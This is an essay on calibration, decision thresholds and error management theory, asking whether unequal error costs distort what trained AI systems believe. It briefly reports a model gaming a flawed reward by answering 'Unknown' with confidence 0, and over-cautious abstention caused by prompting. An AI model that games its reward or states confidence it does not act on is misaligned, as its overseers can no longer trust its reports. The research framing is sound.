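# Do trained AI agents form miscalibrated beliefs when some errors cost more than others?

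## Beliefs, decision thresholds and errors of unequal cost

Many AI systems learn from scores, and these usually penalise some mistakes more than others. Training may penalise a diagnostic model more for missing a disease than for flagging a healthy patient, or a chatbot more for one harmful reply than for a dozen needless refusals. Error management theory, an idea from evolutionary psychology, holds that natural selection favours biased judgement under such conditions. The question is whether training similarly gives AI systems false beliefs about the world, or too much or too little confidence in their own answers.

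A system can guard against the costlier error, such as missing a disease, in two ways. It can come to overestimate the probability of disease, which is belief distortion, or it can keep an accurate belief and act at a lower probability than before, which is a threshold shift. A doctor who orders a scan at a 5% risk of cancer need not think that the patient probably has cancer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Neither decision requires a false belief. But a doctor who wrongly believed that the patient was ill would order the same scan, so an observer could not tell from the decision alone whether the doctor's belief was accurate.

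### Errors, rewards and calibration

A system that must decide whether to act on a possible event can make two errors, a false alarm (acting when the event is absent) and a miss (failing to act when it is present). The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model must decide whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses over two semesters. Needless support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, so the cost ratio is 10.

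In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Misses and false alarms receive negative rewards. Designers often add further rewards or penalties to guide learning, which is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged, and traced some well-known faults of shaping to other additions. When a model trains on human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements of its answers. In most of these arrangements the reward depends only on the action, not on the probability estimate behind it, and a policy need not contain an explicit probability at all.

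A system that does give probabilities is calibrated if they agree with frequencies: of the claims it rates at 70%, about 70% are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

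Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share correct in the bin and conf(b) is the average confidence there. ECE does not show the direction of the error, but calibration bias does. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence. However, opposite errors cancel in this measure. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of its questions and 50% on the rest, and is right 70% of the time in each half. Its calibration bias is zero, although its ECE is 0.2.

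Real models can be badly miscalibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined a language model that its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time, a calibration bias of roughly −0.13. When its stated confidence was 93%, 70% of its forecasts were correct.

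### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the event is real, c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the event is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding goes wrong only if the event is present, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. The two are equal at

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

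The decision threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than holding back. It depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R). Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, and if those costs are swapped, it is about 0.909. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of dropping out, unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Support then has an expected cost of 80 and holding back has an expected cost of 200, so support is the right choice even though the student will probably stay.

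In this formula, the probability describes the world, and the costs affect only the threshold. This separation is a large part of why calibrated probabilities are useful. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that people who have them can adjust the decision rule when the costs change, without relearning anything.

However, training alone may not produce such probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that under a single fixed cost ratio, a classifier needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, and elsewhere it only has to rank cases correctly. With costs of 1 and 10, a system only has to determine whether the chance of dropout is above or below 0.091. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.7 lead to the same choice, and therefore to the same reward if the reward depends only on the choice.

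### Two agents with the same behaviour

Two agents each face a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss. Agent A holds accurate beliefs and acts when the probability p of the event exceeds 0.091. Agent B multiplies the true odds, p / (1 − p), by ten and acts when the resulting probability exceeds 0.5. Some common training methods distort odds in this way.

B's probability passes 0.5 when its inflated odds pass 1. This happens when the true odds pass 1/10, a true probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The agents therefore always make the same choice and earn the same reward. Yet their beliefs can differ widely. At a true probability of 0.2, the odds are 0.25, which B inflates to 2.5, giving it a belief of 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71. Both agents offer support, although A expects the student to stay and B expects the student to leave.

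Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) give the general reason in their discussion of the base rates a classifier relies on. Probabilities and costs enter the expected loss only as products, so different combinations of the two can pose the same decision problem. For A, the comparison is 0.2 × 10 against 0.8 × 1, a ratio of 2.5. B in effect treats the errors as equally costly, and its comparison is 0.71 × 1 against 0.29 × 1, also a ratio of about 2.5.

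Now let both errors cost 1, and let A move its threshold to 0.5 accordingly.

| At a true probability of 0.2 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Choice when a miss costs 10 | act (expected cost 0.8) | act (expected cost 0.8) |
| Choice when a miss costs 1 | hold (expected cost 0.2) | act (expected cost 0.8) |

B's cost on such cases is now four times A's. B's belief, rather than its threshold, reflected the old costs, and that belief did not change when the costs did. Someone using B's probabilities can also count the cost twice. If they take the probabilities at face value and set the threshold at 0.091 because a miss costs 10, they will act whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.01.

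So behaviour under one cost ratio cannot reveal a belief. No number of further observations under the same costs would help.

### Where to look for a belief

It is unclear what it means for a language model to believe something. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable standard for whether a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted in it. The model must use the fact in related tasks, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents facts learned in ordinary training. To study the probabilities a model assigns, researchers look at the probabilities it reports when asked, its choices when the stakes change, and its activations, which are the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input.

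**Reports** are the easiest to collect, and anyone can score them against outcomes. But a report is itself an output, and training can shape it separately from whatever drives decisions. Role-play is the extreme case. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as various historical figures. The model took on the identities almost perfectly, but its internal truth score for falsehoods those figures would have accepted rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

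Researchers can check a model's reported probabilities against its decisions without assuming how the model weighs different errors. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision on the same patient in another. If the reported probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, adding the decision should not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition based on the report. In four medical settings the decisions did improve the prediction, though only a little for the strongest models. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes.

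Choices matter because costs and rewards act on them, but a choice alone is ambiguous. A medical agent that fails to ask a follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat the question as a burden on the patient. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) elicit a probability separately and then fit the costs that best explain the model's choices, which gives an implied cost ratio. This method relies on the model reporting the probability it acts on. If B reported 0.2 while acting on 0.71, the fit would wrongly attribute the difference to its costs.

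A stronger design holds the evidence fixed and varies the stakes. In the dropout study, Yamin and colleagues first ask for a probability without mentioning costs. Then, in a fresh conversation, they state the costs and ask for both a probability and a decision. If the probability changes, the stakes have distorted the reported belief. If the decision contradicts the probability given with it, the model has misapplied the costs. This design would still miss an agent like B, whose beliefs were distorted during training, because B reports 0.71 both times. Detecting that distortion requires comparing B's reports with outcomes. Choices can also wrongly suggest that beliefs are distorted. An agent with accurate beliefs and a threshold stuck at 0.091 would keep acting under equal costs, just as B does.

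**Activations** may contain information that a model computes but does not report. Researchers usually read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. On the forecasting model, the best probe of Sarfati and colleagues had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, although the two were equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The probe was trained on the outcomes, so it could correct the model's errors as well as read its beliefs. Its better calibration therefore does not show that the model held the right probability and misreported it. In Agent B's case, multiplying the odds by ten adds a constant to their logarithm, which a linear probe can learn to subtract. A probe trained on B could be very well calibrated even if 0.71 were the only probability that B ever computed.

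*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) has somewhat better evidence of a real split between internal signals of accuracy and stated confidence. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence, so stated confidence is not simply a rescaled copy of the accuracy signal. Probes are also fragile. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes could fall to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model takes it to be true. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) stresses that reading a state does not show that the state drives behaviour.

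Showing that requires an intervention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain from answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, which is its implicit threshold. They then added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. They estimated that 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed rule for turning confidence into abstention. The 67% probably overstates the role of belief, because their measure of confidence included the probability that the model gave to the abstain option, which is close to being the choice itself. Still, the experiment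 shows that researchers can try to separate belief from threshold inside a working model.

### Bias without unequal costs

Beliefs can be distorted even without unequal error costs, so finding a distorted belief does not show what caused it. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical learner, treat every clue as independent of the others within each class. Elkan notes that their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 as a result.

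Language models show the same thing. Tan and colleagues trained three small language models with several different rewards. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Models trained with that reward tended to be the most overconfident, though it penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Some of the overconfidence may predate this training, since other researchers have found pretrained models overconfident too.

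Excess caution can also have unrelated causes. Some of the other rewards that Tan and colleagues tried were flawed, because a model could score higher by giving an answer sure to be wrong and admitting it than by attempting a hard question. One model began replying "Unknown" with confidence 0. Instructions can also make a model too cautious. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions that Kumaran and colleagues set, although every question had a correct answer among the options. The prompt had warned that some might not, and had added that it was better to be safe than sorry. The warning is relevant to what the model should believe and the advice to how it should weigh errors, but we cannot separate their effects using the abstention rate alone.

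To show that unequal costs cause a bias, a study has to train the same system on the same data under different cost ratios and check whether its beliefs change with the ratio. Even severe miscalibration in a single model could have other causes.

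## Error management theory and its tests on people

Error management theory began as an explanation of why men and women misread each other's intentions. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that some errors of judgement persist because they saved our ancestors from worse ones. When evidence is uncertain, a detector that misses less also raises more false alarms, so its designer has to choose which error to tolerate. Makers of smoke alarms tolerate false alarms because a missed fire does far more harm than an alarm over burnt toast. Haselton and Buss argued that natural selection shapes minds in the same way. If one error did more damage to survival or reproduction than the other over many generations, selection will have favoured a tendency to make the less harmful one, even if that meant more errors in total.

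In a later chapter in *Biases in Social Judgment*, Haselton and Buss (2003) set out three conditions for expecting such a bias. The evidence must be uncertain, the judgement must have repeatedly affected reproductive success, and the two errors (or the two correct judgements) must have had unequal consequences over evolutionary history. Because the consequences that matter are past ones, people can inherit a bias that no longer helps them. The theory therefore differs from the simpler idea that people weigh the consequences they currently face.

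### Snakes, sounds and suitors

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, put the argument into mathematics. Suppose a walker sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, jumping away from a stick costs 1, and failing to jump away from a snake costs 50. The walker does best to jump whenever

P(sight | snake) / P(sight | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

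The right-hand side is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so the walker should jump even if a stick would produce that sight five times as often as a snake would. Sticks were also nine times as common to begin with, so at the point where jumping becomes worthwhile, the odds are 50 to 1 that the object is a stick. The probability of a snake is then 1/51, which is the decision threshold for a cost ratio of 50.

So the mathematics gives a threshold for acting, and the walker who follows it can act while almost certain that there is no snake. Haselton and Nettle nevertheless say the walker adopts the belief that there is one. They define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", and much of the later dispute depends on that definition.

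The best-known example concerns courtship. Haselton and Buss reasoned that for ancestral men, missing a willing partner was worse than a failed pursuit, so men should overestimate women's sexual interest. They also reasoned that for ancestral women, being deserted after conceiving a child was worse than doubting a sincere suitor, so women should underestimate men's commitment. In their first study, 217 undergraduates used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements such as one saying that men tend to fear long-term commitments. Women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average, and men rated it at 3.96. Men also saw more sexual interest in a list of behaviours than women did (3.70 against 3.39), but they did so whether the behaviour was a man's or a woman's, so the difference could reflect a general tendency to see behaviour as sexual.

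In a second study, 121 men and 168 women rated how much sexual intent or commitment various dating behaviours would indicate. Haselton and Buss report that men rated a female partner's sexual intent higher than women rated their own for every behaviour but one. For most behaviours, women also rated a male partner's commitment lower than men rated their own. A strength of these studies is that they measure judgements rather than actions, but nobody knows the true intentions. Because women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations, Haselton and Buss also compared men's ratings with women's ratings of other women.

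Other examples come from perception and learning. Neuhoff moved loudspeakers along cables and found that listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than sounds at the same distance that were getting quieter. Haselton and Nettle explain this by arguing that preparing too early for an approaching object does little harm, while preparing too late can mean injury. In other experiments, people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. This is closer to belief distortion, because the participants misjudged a frequency that the experimenters controlled. The lack of overestimation for damaged outlets, a modern danger, fits the theory's emphasis on ancestral dangers.

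Some of the other examples suggest that the bias is not in what people believe. People preferred sugar from a container labelled "table sugar" to sugar from one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide", although they had just watched the experimenter fill both from the same box. They almost certainly didn't believe that the second container held poison.

### Why distort a belief at all?

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that the theory blurs the distinction between bias in behaviour and bias in belief, each of which has a trivial form and an interesting one. Behaviour is trivially biased if someone takes one option more often than another, and interestingly biased if one type of error outnumbers the other. A man who approaches exactly half the women he meets has no trivial bias, but if nearly all of them would welcome him, his behaviour is interestingly biased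 because almost all his errors are missed opportunities. Beliefs are trivially biased whenever someone thinks one outcome more likely than another, as everyone does about almost everything. The interesting bias in belief, called belief distortion, is a systematic departure from the beliefs of a Bayesian, who starts from justified probabilities and updates them correctly on the evidence.

A person can make mostly one kind of error and still have accurate beliefs. Suppose a man thinks approaching a woman is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1%, and he knows that 2% of women are receptive to him. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will turn him down. His behaviour makes it look as if he overestimates his chances, even though his estimate is correct.

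McKay and Efferson also worked out how strong a belief has to be to produce a strong tendency in behaviour. Their chooser is somewhat erratic but picks the better option more reliably as the difference in payoff grows. To avoid the costlier error with probability C, the chooser must believe in the dangerous state with a probability of at least

[1 / (1 + R)] × [1 + ln(C / (1 − C)) / s]

where R is the cost ratio and s measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. As s becomes very large, this shrinks to the familiar threshold 1 / (1 + R). In the case they plot, C is 0.9 and s is 3. The required belief is then about 0.87 at equal costs, 0.58 when one error costs twice as much as the other, and 0.16 when it costs ten times as much. The steepest fall comes with the first small inequality, so even a modest difference in costs can produce very one-sided behaviour.

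Different mistaken beliefs can also produce the same caution. A person might overestimate the probability of danger, exaggerate how much worse one error is than the other, or be too sure that one is worse at all in her situation. These mistakes can offset each other. Someone who underestimates the probability of a danger will still act more cautiously than she would with accurate beliefs if she exaggerates its harm enough.

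Their most fundamental objection is that distorted beliefs seem to bring no advantage. Expecting an approaching object too early is better than expecting it too late, but estimating its arrival correctly and preparing early is better still. Likewise, a man who thinks that every woman wants him will miss no opportunities, but neither will a man with accurate beliefs and a low enough threshold for acting, and the deluded man may waste effort he needs for other things. The theory therefore needs the assumption, missing from earlier accounts, that something prevents selection from producing accurate beliefs. For instance, the necessary brain circuitry might take too many resources. If estimates of arrival times have to be wrong, early ones are better than late ones.

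McKay and Efferson re-examined the evidence with this in mind. Coughing without an infection is a false alarm, but the low cost of a cough is enough to explain it. In a study by Wilke and Barrett, people searched for items such as fruit on a computer and predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They expected streaks, although the sequence was equivalent to coin tosses. Unequal costs could not explain their guesses, because both kinds of error cost the same. But every guessing strategy earned the same on average, so someone who knew the sequence was random had no reason to avoid betting on streaks.

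In a decisive test, people with the biased belief must choose differently from people with the accurate one. McKay and Efferson suggested telling participants that a shuffled sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two are hits, the chance of a third is 48/98, so someone with the accurate belief should predict a miss, and anyone who keeps betting on streaks loses money on average.

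McKay and Efferson considered the evidence on sexual overperception stronger, because male and female observers of the same conversation gave different ratings, which could not both be right. Even here, men and women might have had different experiences that justified different expectations. McKay and Efferson did not claim this, and they described Haselton and Buss's evidence against a related explanation as convincing.

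### The defenders' reply

In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues accepted that cautious action could in principle protect against the more harmful errors without a biased belief. A pedestrian can look carefully before crossing because she knows how bad a collision would be, without overestimating the number of cars. But this requires good estimates of harms and probabilities, and they listed six reasons why evolution might have produced a biased belief instead. An animal may lack the information, since it often cannot tell that it has made an error, let alone how much the error reduced its number of offspring. Weighing many variables is demanding and prone to error. A bias may take fewer resources to build or run, and it may allow a faster response. It may be easier to evolve from existing brain machinery. Finally, selection proceeds by immediate improvements,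 so it can get stuck on a biased solution if every path to a better one passes through something worse.

This supplies the assumption that McKay and Efferson asked for, but it only partly answers their question. A fixed habit of fleeing at faint noises is as quick as a fixed overestimate of the number of predators, and it takes no more computation. Limits on information, computation and speed can therefore explain why a shortcut would evolve, but not why it would alter the belief rather than the threshold for acting. Existing machinery and the path of evolution could explain that if beliefs happened to be easier to change than thresholds, but someone would have to show this for each bias.

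Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that people are poor Bayesians, and they cited neuroscience on optimism as evidence that biases affect cognition as well as behaviour. But unequal error costs are only one of many reasons people can reason badly. The most general models in their survey don't involve beliefs. In Foster and Kokko's model of superstition, for example, animals evolve to hide at noises that rarely signal a predator, and the same argument would apply to bacteria.

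### An experiment with current costs and an ancestral cue

Ten years after the original critique, Efferson and McKay joined the economist Ernst Fehr to test current costs and evolved bias side by side in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020). They began with a model in which the world is in one of two states, such as snake or stick. People decide one after another, and later people can see earlier choices and learn from them. Each person receives a private signal about the state, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. A cognitive bias makes people perceive "snake" signals too often without realising it.

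In this model, unequal costs lower the level of belief people need before they act, while the bias changes the belief itself, though not always in the wrong direction. Suppose people think that signals are right 60% of the time and the object is really a stick. Unbiased people would perceive "snake" 40% of the time, and a bias raises this to 45%. Someone who gives a snake a one-in-three chance expects to perceive "snake" about 47% of the time, so on average her next signal still lowers her belief, as it should. Someone who gives it a 10% chance expects only 42%, so on average her next signal raises her belief. Beliefs tend to rise from every starting point only if the bias raises the rate of perceiving "snake" above 60%.

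So beliefs often evolve in the correct direction unless the bias is strong. Efferson and colleagues concluded that researchers are most likely to detect a bias where people's beliefs are already close to the truth. Their simulations agreed with the analysis. Beliefs moved consistently in the wrong direction only in populations with biased cognition, but unequal costs could make the "snake" choice common even where few people thought it likely to be right.

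The experiment, run at the University of Zurich, followed the model closely. The 670 participants made 3,365 choices over 20 sessions. In each round, one participant rolled a die out of sight, and the result set the state to red with probability 1/3 or blue with probability 2/3. The others guessed the state in turn, each after seeing a private signal that was right 60% of the time. With equal costs, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. With unequal costs, a guess in the red state earned 6 francs if correct and lost 6 if wrong, while the stakes in the blue state stayed the same. Relative to a correct guess, wrongly guessing blue then cost 12 francs and wrongly guessing red cost 6, a cost ratio of 2.

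Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger an evolved bias called hyperactive agency detection. According to this hypothesis, people came to see intentional agents behind chance events because overlooking a hidden enemy was more dangerous for our ancestors than imagining one. In half of the treatments, participants read "We will punish you" or "We will reward you" in the instructions for the red state. In the other half, they read only that their income would fall or rise. The wording did not affect the payoffs. Combining the two cost structures, the two wordings, and visible or hidden guesses gave eight treatments.

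Unequal costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Most of that change would occur even if participants' beliefs were accurate. The probability of red is about 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. With equal costs, red is the better guess only if its probability is above 50%, so a participant who relies only on her own signal should always guess blue. With unequal costs the threshold falls to 33%, so she should follow her signal, which is red about 47% of the time. Participants guessed red more often than these rules imply under both cost structures. They may have made careless choices, disliked the larger loss or overestimated the chance of red, and we cannot tell which from the guesses alone.

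The agency wording had no detectable effect on choices. This is weak evidence against evolved bias, because a few words on a screen may not have activated it, or may have activated it too weakly to measure. Efferson and colleagues made this point themselves, though they noted that another recent study had also failed to find evidence for this particular bias.

The visible guesses were a separate source of error. When costs were unequal, the greater cost of missing red offset its lower probability, and early guesses could tip a whole group towards either colour. Some groups so converged on the wrong answer, which in the model can happen even if nobody's cognition is biased.

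### Overconfidence in contests

A well-known model appears to show selection favouring false beliefs directly. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Johnson and Fowler consider two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual takes it at no cost. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Expected fitness is therefore

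p_W × (r − c) − p_L × c + p_O × r

where p_W, p_L and p_O are the probabilities of winning a fight, losing a fight and taking an unclaimed resource. Individuals perceive a rival's strength with some error and their own strength with a bias k, which is positive for the overconfident and negative for the underconfident. They claim the resource if they think that they are stronger.

Without perception error there would be no fights, because the weaker individual would always give way. With error, overconfidence leads individuals to claim resources that stronger but more cautious rivals leave alone, and it stops them from walking away from fights they would win. It also makes them lose more fights, so whether overconfidence helps overall depends on the ratio of the resource's benefit to the cost of conflict, r/c.

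In the simplest version of the model, a rival seems either stronger or weaker than it is by a fixed amount. When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is overconfident, by exactly the size of the perception error. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is always stable, and an unbiased population can also be stable, but only if the perception error is small enough. Below 1/3, underconfident individuals can take over the population. Johnson and Fowler also let the perception error vary continuously along a bell curve. In that version, overconfidence wins when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence wins when it is below, so an unbiased population is stable only at that point. The best amount of bias also grows with uncertainty about rivals.

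These results depend on the decision rule. Individuals in the model can only compare strengths and cannot take r and c into account, so selection can adjust only k. But overestimating one's own strength by k leads to exactly the same claims as judging it correctly and challenging any rival who seems stronger by less than k. The model therefore shows that selection favours boldness when prizes are large. The boldness takes the form of a false belief because the decision rule allows no other form. Johnson and Fowler show that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were calculating the expected outcome of a risky choice, and they defend the bias as a simpler way to reach the same result. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argued that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in conflict were still incomplete in crucial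 respects, and that such work must distinguish biased cognition from biased outcomes.

### Wrong priors and altered payoffs

Psychologists who study perception meet the same ambiguity in laboratory data. They often use signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart (the sensitivity, d′) from how readily the observer gives one answer rather than the other (the criterion). A criterion of 0 favours neither answer. For an observer who must label tones as low or high, and who earns nothing for wrong answers, the criterion that earns the most is

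(1 / d′) × ln { [P(low) / P(high)] × [reward for a correct "low" / reward for a correct "high"] }

A negative value means a greater readiness to answer "high". Here too, the criterion depends on probabilities and payoffs only through their product, so a change in either can move it by the same amount.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) applies signal detection theory to an earlier experiment on anxiety and low mood. Participants earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one, and d′ was about 3.5, so the best criterion was −0.4. The average criterion was −0.13 for participants without symptoms and 0.05 for those with symptoms. Both groups answered "high" less readily than they should have, and the group with symptoms was further from the optimum.

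The formula gives the belief that would justify each group's criterion. If participants valued the rewards at face value, those without symptoms behaved as though 72% of the tones were low, and those with symptoms as though 83% were, when the true figure was half. But both groups may have known the true frequencies and cared less about the larger reward. In that case, the participants without symptoms treated it as worth about 1.6 times the smaller one instead of four times, and those with symptoms treated it as worth slightly less than the smaller one. Locke and Robinson add that people who overestimate their own hearing would also keep their criterion too close to 0, because they would trust what they heard too much.

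To separate these explanations, Locke and Robinson proposed measuring each factor separately. Experimenters could vary the share of low tones between blocks and ask participants afterwards how common each tone had been. If a participant's reported frequencies predict her criterion, a mistaken belief about frequency is the likely cause. Separate lottery choices could show how much she values larger rewards.

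### Predictions for selected and trained systems

Unequal error costs should change how a system behaves, whether evolution or a training algorithm shaped it. Johnson and colleagues explicitly extend error management to machines. The extension seems safe for behaviour, since even a smoke alarm follows the same logic. Even a small inequality can change behaviour a lot, as a cost ratio of 2 did in Zurich.

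Distorted beliefs should arise only when something prevents the system from adjusting its threshold for acting or makes its belief easier to adjust. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals became overconfident because their rule for claiming a resource was fixed while their view of themselves could change. If a trained system always acts on whatever it considers more likely than not, and training can change only its probability estimates, then training can account for the costs of errors only by distorting those estimates. If training can also move the threshold, the estimates can stay accurate. When both solutions earn the same reward, the outcome will depend on which one the system learns more easily.

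If unequal error costs have distorted a belief, it should lean towards the less costly error, and lean further as the cost ratio rises. The distortion should also outlast the costs that produced it, as the theory says our fear of snakes has, though a decision threshold that had stopped adjusting would persist in the same way. If Efferson and colleagues are right, a weak distortion will be easy to miss in a system that is still far from the truth, because new evidence will keep making its beliefs more accurate.

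## What decision theory and statistics predict for a trained system

Whether unequal costs distort a belief depends on what training rewards and which parts of the system it can change. For many training set-ups, decision theory and statistics give the best available solution exactly, including the size of any distortion. Training may not find that solution, but the calculation shows which direction the reward favors.

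### A threshold that can move

The expected loss from treating a patient, or from not treating them, depends on the true probability of disease, whatever the system believes. A system that knows this probability and treats when it is above the decision threshold chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every patient, so a system with distorted beliefs can at best do equally well.

Distorted beliefs can lead to decisions as good as those based on accurate beliefs, if the system still makes the useful distinctions between cases and its threshold is adjusted to match the distortion. For example, suppose that patients come in three equally common kinds, with true probabilities of illness of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, and that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10. A system with accurate beliefs treats the second and third kinds, at an average cost of 0.53 per patient. If it multiplies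 all the odds by ten, the patients stay in the same order, so raising the threshold to match leaves its decisions and their cost unchanged. But a system that cannot tell the first two kinds apart, and gives both a probability of 0.125, will treat everyone, at an average cost of 0.68.

Because of this indifference, the outcome depends on the learning process. A simple learner might have one setting that shifts its estimated log-odds and another that shifts its threshold. Only the difference between the two affects its choices, so if both settings learn at the same rate, each training step moves them equally far in opposite directions. If the learner starts with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 0.5, and a miss then comes to cost ten times as much as a false alarm, each setting will supply half of the required shift. The estimated odds end up about 3.2 times too high (the square root of ten),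 so a true probability of 0.2 becomes 0.44, and the threshold falls to 0.24 instead of 0.091. The learner still makes every choice correctly, even though its beliefs are wrong. Real networks do not have two such separate settings, but the example shows that training can distort beliefs even when an adjustable threshold makes the distortion unnecessary.

If training gives any reward for accurate probabilities, however small, the system does better by moving its decision threshold than by distorting its probability estimates. Distorted estimates reduce that reward, and moving the threshold can fully account for some errors being worse than others without distorting anything.

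### Rewards for the probability itself

A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability reports whose expected value is highest when the report is the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a report r by (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

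The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability, p, minimizes the expected penalty. If p is 0.2, reporting 0.71 adds about 0.26 to the expected penalty.

Small changes to the penalty formula can remove the incentive to report the true probability. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability r and the outcome y, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, or p + r(1 − 2p), which is lowest at r = 0 when p is below 0.5 and at r = 1 when p is above 0.5. A system trained on this penalty should therefore claim certainty whenever p is not exactly 0.5, even though the penalty weights both errors equally.

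A system can also receive a proper score for its report and a separate reward for its action that penalizes some errors more than others. As long as the report does not determine the action, the best report is p, even if a miss is penalized a thousand times as heavily as a false alarm. The best action follows from p and the penalties.

The score concerns the probability that the system's information justifies, so it cannot make up for information the system lacks. It also applies only to the stated belief, so a system with distorted internal estimates could correct them before reporting and score as well as a system with accurate ones.

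### Many cost ratios

Rewarding only actions can also favour accurate beliefs if the costs vary and the system can see them. The correct choice depends on whether p exceeds a threshold set by the cost ratio. The threshold is 0.1 for a ratio of 9, 0.2 for a ratio of 4, 0.5 for a ratio of 1, and 0.9 for a ratio of 1/9. To choose correctly at all nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, a system must sort its cases into ten bands of probability. A finer range of costs would narrow the bands.

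This idea leads back to proper scoring rules. Tan and colleagues, building on earlier proposals, consider a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). Answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Now let a model state a confidence c, and treat it as having answered every quiz whose t is below c and abstained from the rest. Adding up the results over all values of t, with a weight w(t) on each, gives a total reward of

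∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t / (1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues prove that for any continuous, positive weighting with a finite first integral, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the Brier score plus 1 for a correct answer. A Brier reward is thus equivalent to a set of decisions, one at every cost ratio.

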